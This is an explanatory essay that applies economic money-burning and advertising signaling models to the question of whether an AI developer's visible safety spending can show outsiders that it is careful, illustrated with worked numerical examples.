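# Can wasteful safety spending show that an AI developer is safe? Money-burning and advertising models

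## Hidden safety, signals and wasted spending

Money-burning models are economic models in which a firm visibly wastes money to prove something about itself that outsiders cannot check. Economists developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to explain advertising. Many expensive commercials feature a film star but contain almost no facts about the product, so customers can learn little from them except that the firm paid for the star. Knowing this may be enough for customers to tell a good product from a bad one, if only a firm with a good product can expect to earn the money back.

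Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem with safety. Customers, investors, regulators and prospective employees want to know how careful a developer is, but they cannot see this from outside, and every developer says it is careful. A careful developer might hope to prove it by visibly spending more than a careless rival would find worth matching. Whether that can work depends on what outsiders can infer from the spending. A developer could pay for excellent safety research and still give them no reason to think it is more careful than its competitors.

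### What outsiders cannot see

In economics, a firm's *type* is what it knows about itself that outsiders do not. Types can vary by degree, but the examples here use only two: a careful developer, which tests its systems thoroughly and holds back a release when the results are bad, and a careless developer, which skimps wherever nobody is likely to notice.

How much a hidden type matters depends on the product. Buyers can inspect a *search good* before they pay. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, gives clothes as an example. Buyers learn the quality of an *experience good*, such as wine, by using it. They cannot judge the quality of a *credence good* even after using it. *Dissipative Advertising Signals Quality even without Repeat Purchases* (Linnemer, 2008) mentions some medical treatments and mechanical repairs. After a repair, a car runs again, but its owner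 never finds out whether it needed the new part.

A programmer will probably know within weeks whether a coding assistant is any good, so in that respect an AI system is an experience good. The developer's care about safety looks much more like a credence good. If serious accidents are rare, even a careless developer's customers will most likely go a year without one, and that year will teach them very little about how careful the developer is.

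In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people could hand a task to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who had no information about quality used the systems too little when poor ones were scarce and too much when poor ones were common, and they improved only slightly over ten rounds. Safety should be harder to judge than the quality tested here, accuracy, which buyers in the simulated market could observe after use.

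The obvious remedy is for firms to prove their quality. As Erlei and colleagues recount, economic theory predicts that firms will disclose their quality voluntarily if buyers can verify it and disclosure costs nothing. The best firm discloses, the next best then has to disclose or be taken for something worse, and so on until only the worst keep quiet. In practice, sellers publish the flattering figures and withhold the others. Burned money is of interest when firms can't prove their quality this way, and Linnemer introduces it as something a firm resorts to when it has no credible certificate or warranty to offer.

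### Signals, and when they separate the types

A *signal* is a visible action from which outsiders infer the type. The theory goes back to the economist Michael Spence. The Nobel Prize organization's page *A. Michael Spence* describes its original application, education as a sign of productivity in the job market. If able workers find a degree easier to earn than less able workers do, an employer can take the degree as evidence of ability, even if the workers learned nothing useful from it.

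The signal works here only because the two workers differ. The *sorting condition* requires that a signal cost the good type less, or pay it more, than the bad type. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) builds this condition into its model by assuming that raising the signal a little further costs higher types less. A press release saying "we take safety seriously" fails the condition completely. It is *cheap talk*, a message that costs nothing to send whether it is true or false, so a careless developer can send it as easily as a careful one.

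Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes the same point about AI companies' ethical declarations, which can show ethical intent only if they reliably accompany ethical conduct. Rosenstock also cautions that outsiders can draw conclusions from any visible act of a company, whether or not the company meant it as a message, so a sincere developer can send an uninformative signal.

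Economists work out when a signal works by looking for an *equilibrium*, an outcome in which no firm would gain by acting differently and outsiders' beliefs match what the firms do. In a *separating equilibrium*, good and bad firms act differently, so outsiders can tell them apart. In a *pooling equilibrium*, they act alike, so the action reveals nothing. According to *No Pain, No Gain* (Kirmani and Rao, 2000), a review of research on how firms signal product quality, separation requires that the good firm do better by signaling and the bad firm do better by not signaling. If both do better by signaling, both will signal, and customers will learn nothing from it.

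### The basic inequality

Burned money, or *dissipative spending*, is visible spending that neither improves the product nor raises demand except by changing what people believe. As a signal it has one odd feature. A degree may be harder for one worker than for another, but a burned dollar costs the careless developer exactly what it costs the careful one. The sorting has to come from the other side of the ledger, from what each developer gains when outsiders take it for careful. Burned money therefore separates the types only if

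gain to the careless developer ≤ amount burned ≤ gain to the careful developer.

Below that range the careless developer would copy the spending, and above it even the careful developer would find the reputation too dear.

Suppose that being thought careful, rather than spending nothing and being thought careless, is worth $130 million to the careless developer and $190 million to the careful one. The careful developer gains more because customers who try its product tend to come back; the next section derives both figures. Suppose also that outsiders will believe that any developer that burns a certain amount of money is careful. The table shows what each developer would then have left, in millions of dollars.

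| Amount burned | Careless developer | Careful developer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +30 | +90 | Both would burn it, so it reveals nothing |
| 130 | 0 | +60 | The careless developer gains nothing by copying |
| 160 | −30 | +30 | Only the careful developer burns it |
| 200 | −70 | −10 | Neither burns it |

Burning any amount from 130 to 190 will separate the careful developer from the careless one. The *least-cost separating amount*, the smallest that the careless developer would not copy, is 130, on the usual assumption that a firm does not copy when it has nothing to gain. A careful developer has no reason to burn more, but 130 is still about 68 percent of what the reputation is worth to it. Frankel and Kartik call this fraction the waste ratio.

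Now let the reputation be worth 190 to both developers. Both would burn any amount below 190, and neither would burn more. At exactly 190 both are indifferent, so an outsider could infer little from what either does. No amount therefore separates them. Even a very large sum can separate two developers only if it falls between what each would gain from the reputation, and those gains may be equal. The careless developer may even have more to gain from looking careful, if carelessness costs less and leaves a larger profit on every sale.

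A gap doesn't guarantee separation either. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) includes a version of Spence's job market in which the higher wage is worth the cost of the signal to the able worker but not to the less able one. That market has both a separating equilibrium and a pooling equilibrium. The same can happen with burned money. If outsiders ignore a developer's spending, no developer has a reason to burn money, and because nobody does, the outsiders never discover that they were missing something. The inequality describes when separation is possible, but theorists need extra assumptions about beliefs to determine whether people actually read the spending that way.

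An outsider who sees a developer burn 150 can conclude that it is careful only if she also knows that a careless developer would have gained less than 150. Kirmani and Rao think this requirement may be the greatest weakness of signaling models, since customers who cannot judge the product would have to know the seller's margins and market share. They suggest that perhaps only business buyers, such as governments negotiating a contract, could get such figures. If the careless developer's gain might be anywhere between 100 and 180, burning 150 at most suggests that a developer is careful.

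### Waste, investment or bond

In the models so far, the only effect of safety spending is to make people believe the developer is safe. Real safety spending rarely has only that effect. A dollar of it may improve safety in ways outsiders can't see, signal that the developer is safe, or be wasted.

A dollar of safety spending may be *waste* in the sense just described. Linnemer compares dissipative advertising to "burning money in public", and the standard example is hiring a celebrity for a commercial when an unknown actor would have done. If the inequality holds, outsiders may infer the developer's type from such spending.

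Safety spending may be an *investment* that makes the product safer. An outsider can then infer that the system is safer, whoever spent the money, but the spending is weaker evidence of the developer's type. Suppose that a $150 million testing program spares whichever developer runs it $40 million in later repairs and lawsuits. The net cost is $110 million, which the careless developer would happily pay for a reputation worth $130 million to it. Only the net cost counts toward the inequality, so useful spending has to be larger than wasteful spending to prove the same thing. *Demand-enhancing advertising*, which raises sales even when beliefs about quality stay the same, also recovers part of its cost. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that signaling activities such as education can have benefits of their own, but set those benefits aside to measure the waste.

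The dollar may instead be part of a *bond*, something of value that the developer loses if outsiders catch it misbehaving. In the model from *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981), all firms have the same technology and no manager values honesty for its own sake, so outsiders have no good type to discover. A firm keeps its promise when cheating would cost it more in future profits than it would gain immediately. Outsiders learn from a bond that the developer has a reason to behave, and that reason lasts only as long as the possible loss exceeds the gain from misbehaving.

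The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Kirmani and Rao use "bond" for both money already spent on advertising and future profits at risk, though they separate losses that a firm bears regardless from losses that it bears only if its claim proves false. Below, "bond" refers only to the second kind of loss. They also reserve signals for cases where a seller's quality is fixed, and look to incentives where the seller can change it from one sale to the next. A developer's care about safety is probably partly fixed and partly changeable, since habits and staff change slowly but managers in a hurry can skip a test next month.

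One expenditure can also combine investment, waste and a bond. If a developer founds a safety institute, the salaries of people who find and fix faults are investment, the architect's fee for a spectacular building is mostly waste, and the institute's reputation, which a scandal would destroy, is a bond. An outsider who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it supports each inference.

### The gestures and the rival accounts

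The gestures examined later are announcements, staffing and branding. Announcements include published principles, commitments and reports, which cost little to write but may be expensive to honor. Staffing means hiring safety researchers and giving them money and computing power. Branding means trying to make the whole company known as the safe one, and it is the closest of the three to the advertising that economists had in mind. Rosenstock points out that workers, competitors, consumers and regulators can each interpret the same gesture differently.

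Economists disagree about what wasteful spending can show. Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that expense alone can reveal quality, because good firms win repeat customers and bad firms do not. Critics reply that a good firm can often distinguish itself more cheaply through its price, or by forgoing advertising that would have increased sales, and would then have no reason to waste money. On the bond account, visible spending reassures people because the firm stands to lose the value of that spending if it cheats.

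If safety is a credence good, it raises a difficulty for all of these models. Kirmani and Rao consider signals unlikely to work for such products, because customers who never learn the quality can't punish a firm that lied about it. But in Linnemer's model, which has no repeat purchases and also covers credence goods, a firm can still prove its quality by burning money and adjusting its price, provided that production costs are uncertain as well as quality. The firm has to burn everything its better quality would have earned, so it ends up no richer than a bad firm with the same costs.

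## The case that wasted spending reveals quality

### Nelson's argument

The idea that buyers can learn something from an expensive advertisement that gives no information about the product comes from Phillip Nelson's articles of 1970 and 1974. *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) illustrates it with a commercial for the newly launched Diet Coke. The commercial showed a packed concert hall, a long line of dancers and a row of highly paid celebrities, and told viewers only that Diet Coke was the reason for the gathering. Around the same time, Ford advertised its Ranger truck by dropping trucks out of airplanes alongside half a dozen parachutists.

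Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only after use. A seller gains little by lying about a search good, so an advertisement can simply describe it. But any seller can claim that an experience good is high quality, so sensible buyers will ignore the claim unless liars face heavy penalties. Buyers and the makers of the best products still want to find each other, and Nelson suggested that buyers could go by how heavily a seller advertises, regardless of the content. If good brands advertise more than bad ones, it is rational to respond even to an empty advertisement.

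Nelson's main explanation for why good brands would advertise more was repeat purchases. A first sale is worth more to a good firm, whose satisfied customers return, than to a bad firm, whose customers try the product once and leave. This *repeat-business effect* means a good firm will pay more than a bad one to win a new customer.

Nelson's own version was slightly different (Bagwell 2003, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*). He argued that advertising reminds people of their past experience with a product, which helps only a seller whose customers remember the product fondly. Later economists dropped the part about memory and kept the part about the higher value of a first sale. Nelson also thought that efficient firms gain the most from extra demand, so heavy advertising could reveal low costs as well as satisfied customers. Costs matter a great deal to the argument, though often in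 the opposite direction.

### Where 190 and 130 come from

Suppose that AI developers sell one-year contracts to businesses at a fixed price of $1 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, serving a customer costs nothing, a dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar now, and a developer that customers believe to be careless sells nothing. If customers believe a developer is careful, 100 of them sign up. The careful developer keeps 90 of them for a second year and the careless one keeps 30. The reputation is therefore worth, in millions of dollars,

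careful developer: 100 + 90 = 190

careless developer: 100 + 30 = 130.

Both developers earn the same in the first year, so the difference of 60 comes entirely from renewals. If they kept equal shares of their customers, burning money could not distinguish them. The argument therefore needs safety to be at least partly an experience good, meaning that something customers notice during the first year must be related to how careful the developer is. Carelessness might show up as leaked customer data or embarrassing answers long before it causes a serious accident.

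The least-cost separating amount, 130, is more than the 100 that either developer earns in the first year, so a developer that burns it has lost 30 by the end of that year. The careful developer still ends up with a profit because 90 customers renew, while the careless one would only break even with its 30 renewals. An outsider who sees a developer take such a loss on purpose can infer that it expects its customers to stay.

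One problem for this reasoning is that outsiders might ignore the spending, or demand far more of it than necessary. Milgrom and Roberts address the excessive demands by assuming that customers don't suspect firms of burning money when they couldn't possibly gain from it. A careless developer that burned 140 would lose 10 even if everybody then believed it was careful, so it would do better to burn nothing, even if everybody then thought it careless. Customers who see a developer burn 140, or any other amount above 130, should therefore conclude that it is careful. A careful developer doesn't need to burn 180 to convince them.

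Milgrom and Roberts use a test proposed by the economist David Kreps to rule out the pooling equilibrium, in which neither developer burns money. Suppose that customers cannot tell the developers apart and buy 50 contracts from each. Each developer then gets half of the income it would earn from serving every customer, so the careful one earns 95 over two years and the careless one 65. Now suppose that one developer burns 80. Even if this convinced every customer that it was careful, a careless developer would be left with 130 − 80 = 50, which is less than 65. A careful developer would be left with 190 − 80 = 110, which is more than 95. Only a careful developer could have a reason to burn the money, so customers should believe that the one that did so is careful. Once customers reason this way, the careful developer will burn the money, and pooling is no longer an equilibrium.

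Real customers may not reason this carefully. But Milgrom and Roberts point out that customers need less information than one might expect to tell good firms from bad ones by their spending. They need to know how much spending would deter a bad firm, but not what a good firm earns or how common good firms are. This only partly answers Kirmani and Rao's worry that customers don't know sellers' margins, since the amount that deters a bad firm depends on that firm's margins.

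### Advertising as an entry fee

The argument so far has assumed that serving a customer costs nothing. In 1978 the economist Richard Schmalensee pointed out that a good product may well cost more to make than a bad one, in which case the firm selling the bad one earns more on each sale at the same price. In his model, as Bagwell recounts, firms with worse products can end up advertising more. Schmalensee acknowledged as a weakness that buyers in the model respond to advertising even though it indicates a worse product.

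To apply the objection to the running example, suppose that safeguards cost the careful developer $100,000 per contract per year and that the careless developer still has no costs. The careful developer's gain falls from 190 to 171, and burning money can still separate the two. At about $316,000 per contract, its gain falls to 130, the same as the careless developer's, and no amount of burned money can separate them. At $400,000, it gains only 114, so the careless developer would outbid it for the reputation.

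In 1984, Kihlstrom and Riordan worked out which kinds of cost matter when firms are too small to set their own prices. In their model, supply and demand set one price for products that buyers believe are good and another for products they believe are bad. A firm's advertising determines which price it gets. Bagwell compares the advertising to an "entry fee" for the high-quality market. Only good firms will pay the fee if it is more than a bad firm could earn in that market but less than a good firm could.

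Kihlstrom and Riordan present two models, which differ in what happens to a good firm that does not advertise. In one, buyers eventually recognize every good firm anyway, so advertising gains a good firm only the business it would have missed until then. Suppose that this is one year's business, 100 contracts at $1 million each, and that serving a contract costs the careful developer $400,000 and the careless one $200,000. Before the advertising fee, the careful developer then gains $60 million from advertising and the careless one gains $80 million, so any fee that deters the careless developer also deters the careful one. The careful developer has as many loyal customers as before, but they give it no additional reason to advertise, because it would have had them in the second year anyway.

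Kihlstrom and Riordan conclude that advertising can signal quality in this model if and only if a good product requires investments in specialized assets that raise fixed costs but not marginal costs. Fixed costs stay the same however much a firm sells, and marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. A testing laboratory is a fixed cost that doesn't reduce the profit on an extra contract. Bagwell states the requirement for a one-period version more strictly, saying that the good product's marginal cost has to be sufficiently lower than the bad product's. If the two developers in the example swapped their serving costs, the careful one would gain 80 and the careless one 60, so only the careful one would profit from paying a fee between those amounts.

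In the other model, a good firm that does not advertise never gets a good reputation, so its advertising brings in the renewals as well. With the same renewal rates and serving costs as before ($400,000 for the careful developer and $200,000 for the careless one), the careful developer gains 190 × 0.6 = 114 and the careless one 130 × 0.8 = 104. Only the careful developer would therefore gain from paying a fee between 104 and 114, even though its serving costs are twice as high. Kihlstrom and Riordan find that advertising might signal quality in this model even if bad products are somewhat cheaper to make.

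Nelson's argument therefore depends on what would have happened without the advertising. If independent evaluators will identify the careful developer within a year anyway, that developer cannot count its loyal customers as a return on the money it burns now.

### Choosing the price and the waste together

Most firms set their own prices, which leaves a gap in Nelson's argument. Milgrom and Roberts set out to close it. A firm that wants more people to try its product could cut the price instead of advertising. And if advertising convinced people that the product was good, the firm would probably want to change its price. If good and bad firms charged different prices, customers could judge quality by price, and firms wouldn't need to burn money.

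Milgrom and Roberts study a single firm with a new product. Research has already made the product good or bad, and the firm knows which. It only has to decide how to sell the product. It is not tempted to cut quality later, and a bad product need not be cheaper to make. Milgrom and Roberts write about advertising, but their analysis covers any visible expense that carries no direct information and has no other effect on demand or costs, such as a shop in an expensive district. The analysis is of little use for established brands.

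In the two-period version, the firm first chooses an introductory price *P* and an amount *A* to burn. Customers see both, form a belief about quality and decide whether to buy. Buyers learn whether the product satisfies them. The firm then sets a new price, and the satisfied customers decide whether to buy again. Quality means the probability that the product will satisfy a customer, so both good and bad products satisfy some customers and not others.

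Write π(*P*, true quality, believed quality) for the firm's profit over both periods before it pays for the burned money, with *H* for high quality and *L* for low. If customers know that a firm is bad, it can do no better than charge its ordinary price and burn nothing. Call the resulting profit *B*. A good firm also has the option of letting customers think it is bad and making the best of it. Call that profit *G*. Separation is possible exactly when there is some price and some amount of burned money for which

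π(*P*, *L*, *H*) − *B* ≤ *A* ≤ π(*P*, *H*, *H*) − *G*.

The left side is what a bad firm would gain by passing for good at that price, and the right side is what a good firm gains when customers recognize it as good. At the running example's fixed price, these are 130 and 190.

Many combinations of price and waste may satisfy the condition, and the good firm will pick the most profitable. It solves the problem

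maximize π(*P*, *H*, *H*) − *A*, subject to π(*P*, *L*, *H*) − *A* ≤ *B*.

The constraint is that a bad firm must not gain by copying. If the good firm burns anything at all, it burns only just enough to satisfy this, so *A* = π(*P*, *L*, *H*) − *B*. After substituting that into the first expression and dropping the constant *B*, the firm is choosing its price to maximize

π(*P*, *H*, *H*) − π(*P*, *L*, *H*).

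A good firm's advantage over a bad firm that imitates it is the difference between what the two would earn at the same price if customers believed both were good. The good firm chooses the price at which this advantage is greatest. If a bad firm would still want to copy it at that price, the good firm also burns enough money to prevent that.

Burning a dollar costs a good firm and a bad firm the same amount, but changing the price can cost one more than the other. A good firm that wants to set itself apart should therefore change its price rather than burn money, as long as the change hurts a bad firm more. It should burn money only once a further price change would hurt both equally.

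Bagwell explains how such a balance can arise. When a firm raises its introductory price, it loses some customers. If good products cost more to make, this hurts the good firm less at first, because each lost sale saves it more in production costs. But it hurts the good firm more in the second period, because more of its lost customers would have bought again. The two effects can cancel out, and then the good firm may have no better option than to combine an unusual price with wasteful spending.

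A good firm burns money only when both effects are present. Without the repeat-business effect, a good firm with higher unit costs would keep raising its price, and it never burns money in the one-period models of the next section. If the good product costs no more to make than the bad one, a price rise hurts the good firm more than the bad one in both periods, so the good firm does best with a low introductory price and no advertising.

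Sometimes a good firm can reveal its quality by doing what it would do anyway. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a good product that is very expensive to make and has only a small market. Its ordinary price may be so high that a firm with a cheap, bad product would rather sell to the mass market than copy that price. At the other extreme, a good product may be so cheap to make that the firm would charge very little at first, or hand out free samples, just to win repeat customers. A bad firm could not recover the cost of doing the same.

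### A worked market

Milgrom and Roberts apply this reasoning to a market where customers differ in how much they value a satisfactory product, with values spread evenly from zero to some maximum. Each customer wants at most one unit per period, and all are equally likely to be satisfied. An example with invented numbers shows how price and waste combine in such a market.

Suppose 100 potential customers value a year of satisfactory service at amounts ranging from zero to $10 million. The careful developer's system satisfies 90 percent of those who try it, and the careless developer's satisfies 30 percent. Serving a customer for a year costs the careful developer $1.2 million and the careless one nothing. In the first year, a customer who believes a developer is careful will pay up to 90 percent of her valuation, because the system may not satisfy her. Once satisfied, she will pay up to her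 full valuation.

If customers could tell the careful developer from the careless one, the careful one would charge $5.07 million in the first year and earn $343 million over the two years, and the careless one would earn $150 million. Customers cannot tell them apart, so the careful developer has the options below. In the first three rows, it burns just enough money that the careless developer would gain nothing by copying it.

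| What the careful developer does | First-year price ($ million) | Amount burned ($ million) | Profit left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its ordinary price and burns money | 5.07 | 145 | 198 |
| Raises its price and burns money | 6.21 | 107 | 208 |
| Relies on a high price alone | 7.68 | 0 | 192 |
| Lets customers think it is careless | 1.79 | 0 | 197 |

The best option combines a higher price with burned money. At $6.21 million, 31 customers buy in the first year. Raising the price just enough to lose one more would cost the careful developer $1.2 million less than an imitator in the first year, because the careful developer would not have to serve that customer. In the second year, it would cost the careful developer about $2.34 million and the imitator about $1.14 million, after allowing for the slightly higher price that their remaining satisfied customers would pay. This $1.2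 million disadvantage cancels out the first-year advantage. Beyond this point, it is cheaper for the careful developer to burn money than to raise its price further.

The careful developer may also gain little by proving that it is careful. In this example, it ends up only $11 million better off than if it had let customers think it was careless. If it could not burn money, it would have to rely on a high price alone. That would leave it worse off than if customers thought it was careless, so it would not try to prove otherwise.

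Milgrom and Roberts use the same comparison to argue that banning wasteful advertising could be a mistake. In the case they consider, a good firm can still prove its quality through its price, but it has to charge more than it would if it could advertise. Its profit falls, a bad firm's stays the same, and customers pay more without learning more. They also acknowledge that in their specific market, the conditions that rule out pooling hold almost everywhere, but not everywhere, so a few pooling equilibria can survive.

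### Competitors who know each other's quality

Milgrom and Roberts's model has a single seller, which customers think could be good or bad, but AI developers have real competitors. *Price Competition and Advertising Signals*, a 1999 working paper by Hertzendorf and Overgaard that they published in a later version in 2001, models a market with two firms, one good and one bad. Both firms know which is which, but customers know only that there is one of each. Customers see both firms' prices and advertising before they buy. The firms sell for one period and have the same unit cost, so the model contains neither of the effects that waste depended on in the earlier analysis.

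If customers knew which firm was which, the good firm would charge more and both would make a profit. Hertzendorf and Overgaard prove that customers who don't know can never identify the good firm from these prices, because the bad firm would always copy the good one's price. Customers would then see two identical offers and choose at random. By their formulas, a bad firm with 80 percent of its rival's quality, for example, would earn about 3.4 times as much by copying as by charging its own ordinary price.

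The good firm can respond by raising its price further. This makes copying less attractive for the bad firm, because fewer people buy at the higher price. It also makes honesty more attractive, because some of the good firm's customers move to the bad firm, which can then raise its own price. Advertising only makes copying more expensive. When the difference in quality is large, the good firm therefore uses price alone.

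When the products are more alike, the good firm loses too much by doing this, because even a small price rise sends many of its customers to the competitor. Price alone can separate the firms only if the bad firm's quality is no more than about 60 percent of the good firm's. Above that level, the good firm has to advertise. Hertzendorf and Overgaard show that with advertising available, separation is possible however small the quality difference is. Advertising spending is highest at intermediate differences and falls toward zero when the products are nearly the same, because the good firm then gains very little by standing out.

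Claude Fluet and Paolo Garella studied a similar market in which the better product costs more to make. Bagwell reports their finding that the firm with the better product advertises in every separating equilibrium, as long as the difference in quality is not too large. Competition can therefore lead a firm to signal quality through wasteful advertising even when customers never buy again.

The result relies on strong assumptions about what firms and customers know. Hertzendorf and Overgaard think it reasonable to assume that firms know each other's quality, since a firm can test a competitor's product far more easily than a typical consumer can. Like most signaling models, theirs also assumes that customers know exactly how good the good product is and how bad the bad one is, which they admit is harder to justify. AI developers can test each other's released systems, but they may find it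 harder to learn whether a competitor skipped a safety test before release. Outsiders also can't be sure that at least one of two developers is careful.

### Safeguards that make every request more expensive

Suppose a careful AI developer uses a second model to screen every request and answer, and pays people to review the doubtful cases. Each request then costs it more than it costs a careless competitor. Suppose also that customers return more often to the careful developer. Under these conditions, Milgrom and Roberts find that wasteful spending can help signal quality. Their model suggests that the careful developer may introduce a new system at an unusually high price and also visibly spend money on something of no use to its customers. It would stop this spending once customers had found out for themselves how good the system was.

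Much of the cost of being careful is fixed. A developer may spend months testing a system before release, and that costs the same whether the system then answers a thousand questions or a billion. If testing is the only extra cost, the careful developer's cost per request is no higher, and in Milgrom and Roberts's model it would do best to set a low introductory price and burn no money. Kihlstrom and Riordan's models of competitive firms lead to almost the opposite conclusion. Advertising can signal quality when quality raises fixed costs, but higher marginal costs rule this out in the model where buyers eventually recognize every good firm. Milgrom and Roberts's model probably fits the large AI developers better, because they set their own prices, but a small company reselling a standard service at the going rate may be closer to Kihlstrom and Riordan's firms.

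To use Nelson's argument, an outsider would therefore need to know what share of each request's price goes to the added cost of the safeguards. At the fixed price in the running example, the argument fails once that share reaches about 32 percent. This limit depends on the renewal rates of 90 and 30 percent. If the careless developer kept 60 customers instead of 30, its gain would be 160, and safeguards costing about 16 percent of the price would eliminate the difference between the two developers' gains.

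The renewal rates are also the hardest part of the example to defend when it is applied to safety. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a customer who tries the product learns for certain whether it suits her. Ignatius Horstmann and Glenn MacDonald studied a market in which a good product only satisfies people more often than a bad one, so a customer who was happy last year may be unhappy this year. In Bagwell's summary, advertising in that market reveals nothing about a new product and gives only imperfect evidence about an established one. Safety looks more like this second market, since serious accidents are rare.

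A few well-informed customers might make up for this. Bagwell describes Linnemer's 2002 one-period model, in which some customers know the quality from the start and the good product costs more to make. The good firm's profit from these customers replaces the profit from renewals in Milgrom and Roberts's model, and the firm may again combine a high price with burned money if the number of informed customers is neither too small nor too large. Banks or government departments that thoroughly test an AI system before signing a contract could be such customers, if their tests can detect carelessness.

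## The case that price and restraint do better than waste

In the last worked example, the careful developer burned money only because satisfied customers came back. If customers buy only once, the developer should not burn any. Bagwell gives a short version of the proof of this result, which Per Baltzer Overgaard reached in 1991. A good firm that can choose its own price proves its quality by giving up sales, and wasting money as well would only reduce its profit.

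### One sale and a free choice of price

The market has a single developer, and customers don't know whether it is careful or careless. It chooses a price and an amount of money to burn, and customers see both before deciding whether to buy. Suppose the developer sells one-year AI contracts and all amounts are in millions of dollars. At a price of *P*, it sells 10 − *P* contracts if customers believe it is careful and 8 − *P* if they believe it is careless. Each contract costs a careful developer 2, because of its safeguards, and a careless one nothing.

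If customers know that a developer is careless, it does best to charge 4, which sells four contracts and earns 16. A careful developer would like to charge 6, sell four contracts and earn (6 − 2) × 4 = 16. But if customers took that price as proof of care, a careless developer could also charge 6 and earn 24. The careful developer therefore has to burn money, raise its price or do both, until a careless developer that copied it would earn no more than 16.

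| Price | Contracts sold | Copier's profit before burning | Amount burned | Careful developer's final profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 12 |

If the careful developer charges the ordinary price and burns enough money to prove it is careful, it earns 8. It could earn 9 by charging 5 and letting customers think it was careless, so it prefers not to burn the money. Raising the price to 8 leaves it with 12, so it then prefers to prove that it is careful.

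The price works better because the two developers don't lose the same amount when a customer walks away. The careful developer at least saves the 2 that it would have spent on serving her, and the careless one saves nothing. A burned dollar costs both of them a dollar. Bagwell turns this into a general formula. Take two combinations of price and burned money that would leave a copier equally well off. By moving from one to the other, the good firm gains

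(its unit cost − the bad firm's unit cost) × (sales it gives up).

In the example, the careful developer gives up two contracts by moving from the top row of the table to the bottom row. Each contract would cost it 2 more to serve than it would cost a copier, so it gains 4.

The full proof uses a Lagrangian, an expression that combines the good firm's profit with the condition that a bad firm must not gain by copying:

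Π<sub>H</sub>(*P*) − *A* + λ[*B* − Π<sub>L</sub>(*P*) + *A*].

Π<sub>H</sub>(*P*) and Π<sub>L</sub>(*P*) are what a good and a bad firm would earn at price *P* if customers believed they were good. *A* is the amount burned, and *B* is what a bad firm earns when customers know it is bad. The square brackets contain the bad firm's loss from copying the good firm, which must not be negative. The multiplier λ is what the good firm would gain if copying became one dollar less attractive. The terms in *A* add up to −(1 − λ)*A*. Burning a dollar costs the good firm that dollar but gains it λ dollars by making copying less attractive, so if λ is less than one, the firm should burn nothing.

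Bagwell shows that λ is always between zero and one in this market when the two unit costs differ. In the example it is two thirds. Burning 1 would let the careful developer cut its price from 8 to about 7.83 without attracting a copier. It would earn 12.66 instead of 12 before subtracting the burned money, so it would spend 1 to gain 0.66. In Milgrom and Roberts's two-period market, lost renewals can raise λ to exactly one, which is why a good firm may burn money there.

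The proof also covers a careful developer with lower unit costs, perhaps because a well-tested system breaks down less often. If the costs in the example are swapped, a contract costs the careful developer nothing and the careless one 2. The careful developer should then charge about 3.35, well below its ordinary price of 5, and it keeps 22.3. It would keep 19 if it charged its ordinary price and burned money instead.

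Price loses its advantage over burning money only if the two developers have equal unit costs. If neither has any unit costs, the careful developer can charge 5 and burn 9, or charge 8 and burn nothing. Either way it earns 16, the same as it would if customers thought it was careless. This case matters for AI because testing before release is a fixed cost, which does not raise unit costs. Without repeat business, a developer whose care consists only of such testing gains nothing by proving that it is careful.

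### When the worse product gets more advertising

The cost difference that makes a high price convincing can make heavy advertising misleading if firms cannot set their own prices. Schmalensee (1978) assumed that all sellers charge the same price and found that firms with worse products can end up advertising more. Suppose that both developers in the example have to charge 6, and that being thought careful wins either of them two extra contracts. These contracts are worth 8 to the careful developer and 12 to the careless one, whose costs are lower, so the careless one will pay more for any campaign that persuades customers.

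Customers who understood this would treat a lavish campaign as a warning, so no firm would pay for one. An outsider trying to learn from an AI developer's spending therefore also needs to know whether the developer can choose its price. If competition has forced all developers to charge about the same for a subscription, high spending may just reflect a high margin.

### Buyers who see only part of the spending

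The models so far assume that customers know exactly how much a firm burned, but real customers see a few commercials and have to guess the rest. Hertzendorf (1993), in *I'm Not a High-Quality Firm -- But I Play One on TV*, found that when customers see advertising this imperfectly, a firm never uses price and advertising together to separate itself from low-quality firms. It advertises only if its price reveals nothing about quality.

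Hertzendorf (1996), in *A Game Theory Model of Celebrity Endorsements*, gives a short proof that commercials are unnecessary when price already reveals quality. Suppose a good firm charges 8 and runs commercials, while a bad firm charges 4. A customer who misses every commercial still sees the price of 8 and concludes that the product is good, because only the good firm charges that much. The good firm could therefore save money by canceling all its commercials, without changing anybody's mind. The proof requires only that a customer might plausibly miss all of them.

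If both types charge the same price, customers can still learn something from advertising, but less than if they saw all of it. A bad firm can run a smaller campaign and hope that customers mistake it for part of a larger one. Hertzendorf thinks this is why firms hire celebrities. Somebody who sees a single commercial with Elton John in it can infer that the firm has spent millions, because his fee is that high. Celebrities don't solve the problem completely, though. In one of the 1996 examples, more commercials from other companies make the good firm's own harder to spot. The good firm responds by running two commercials instead of one and halving the endorsement fee, and its profit falls from 2 to 1.7.

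Outsiders miss most safety spending, much as customers miss commercials. They may read a few research papers and hear about a prominent new employee, but they don't see how much computing power the safety team gets. They can easily look up the product's price. If they can already tell from that price how careful the developer is, Hertzendorf's argument implies that the developer gains nothing by also wasting money. If the price tells them nothing, the developer needs a visible gesture whose cost they can estimate.

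### Advertising conspicuously little

Real advertising usually brings in customers even if it does not change their beliefs about quality. *Look How Little I'm Advertising!* (Bagwell and Overgaard, 2005) studies this demand-enhancing kind in a market without repeat purchases, where the good product costs more to make. To show that it can afford to lose sales, the good firm raises its price and cuts its advertising. It behaves as it would if everybody knew it was good and its unit costs were even higher.

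Bagwell and Overgaard's main finding is that the good firm can cut its advertising so much that it advertises less than the bad one, even if it would have advertised more had customers known the quality of both. They prove this under mild conditions for advertising that reaches more potential buyers, and they also study advertising that makes people willing to pay more.

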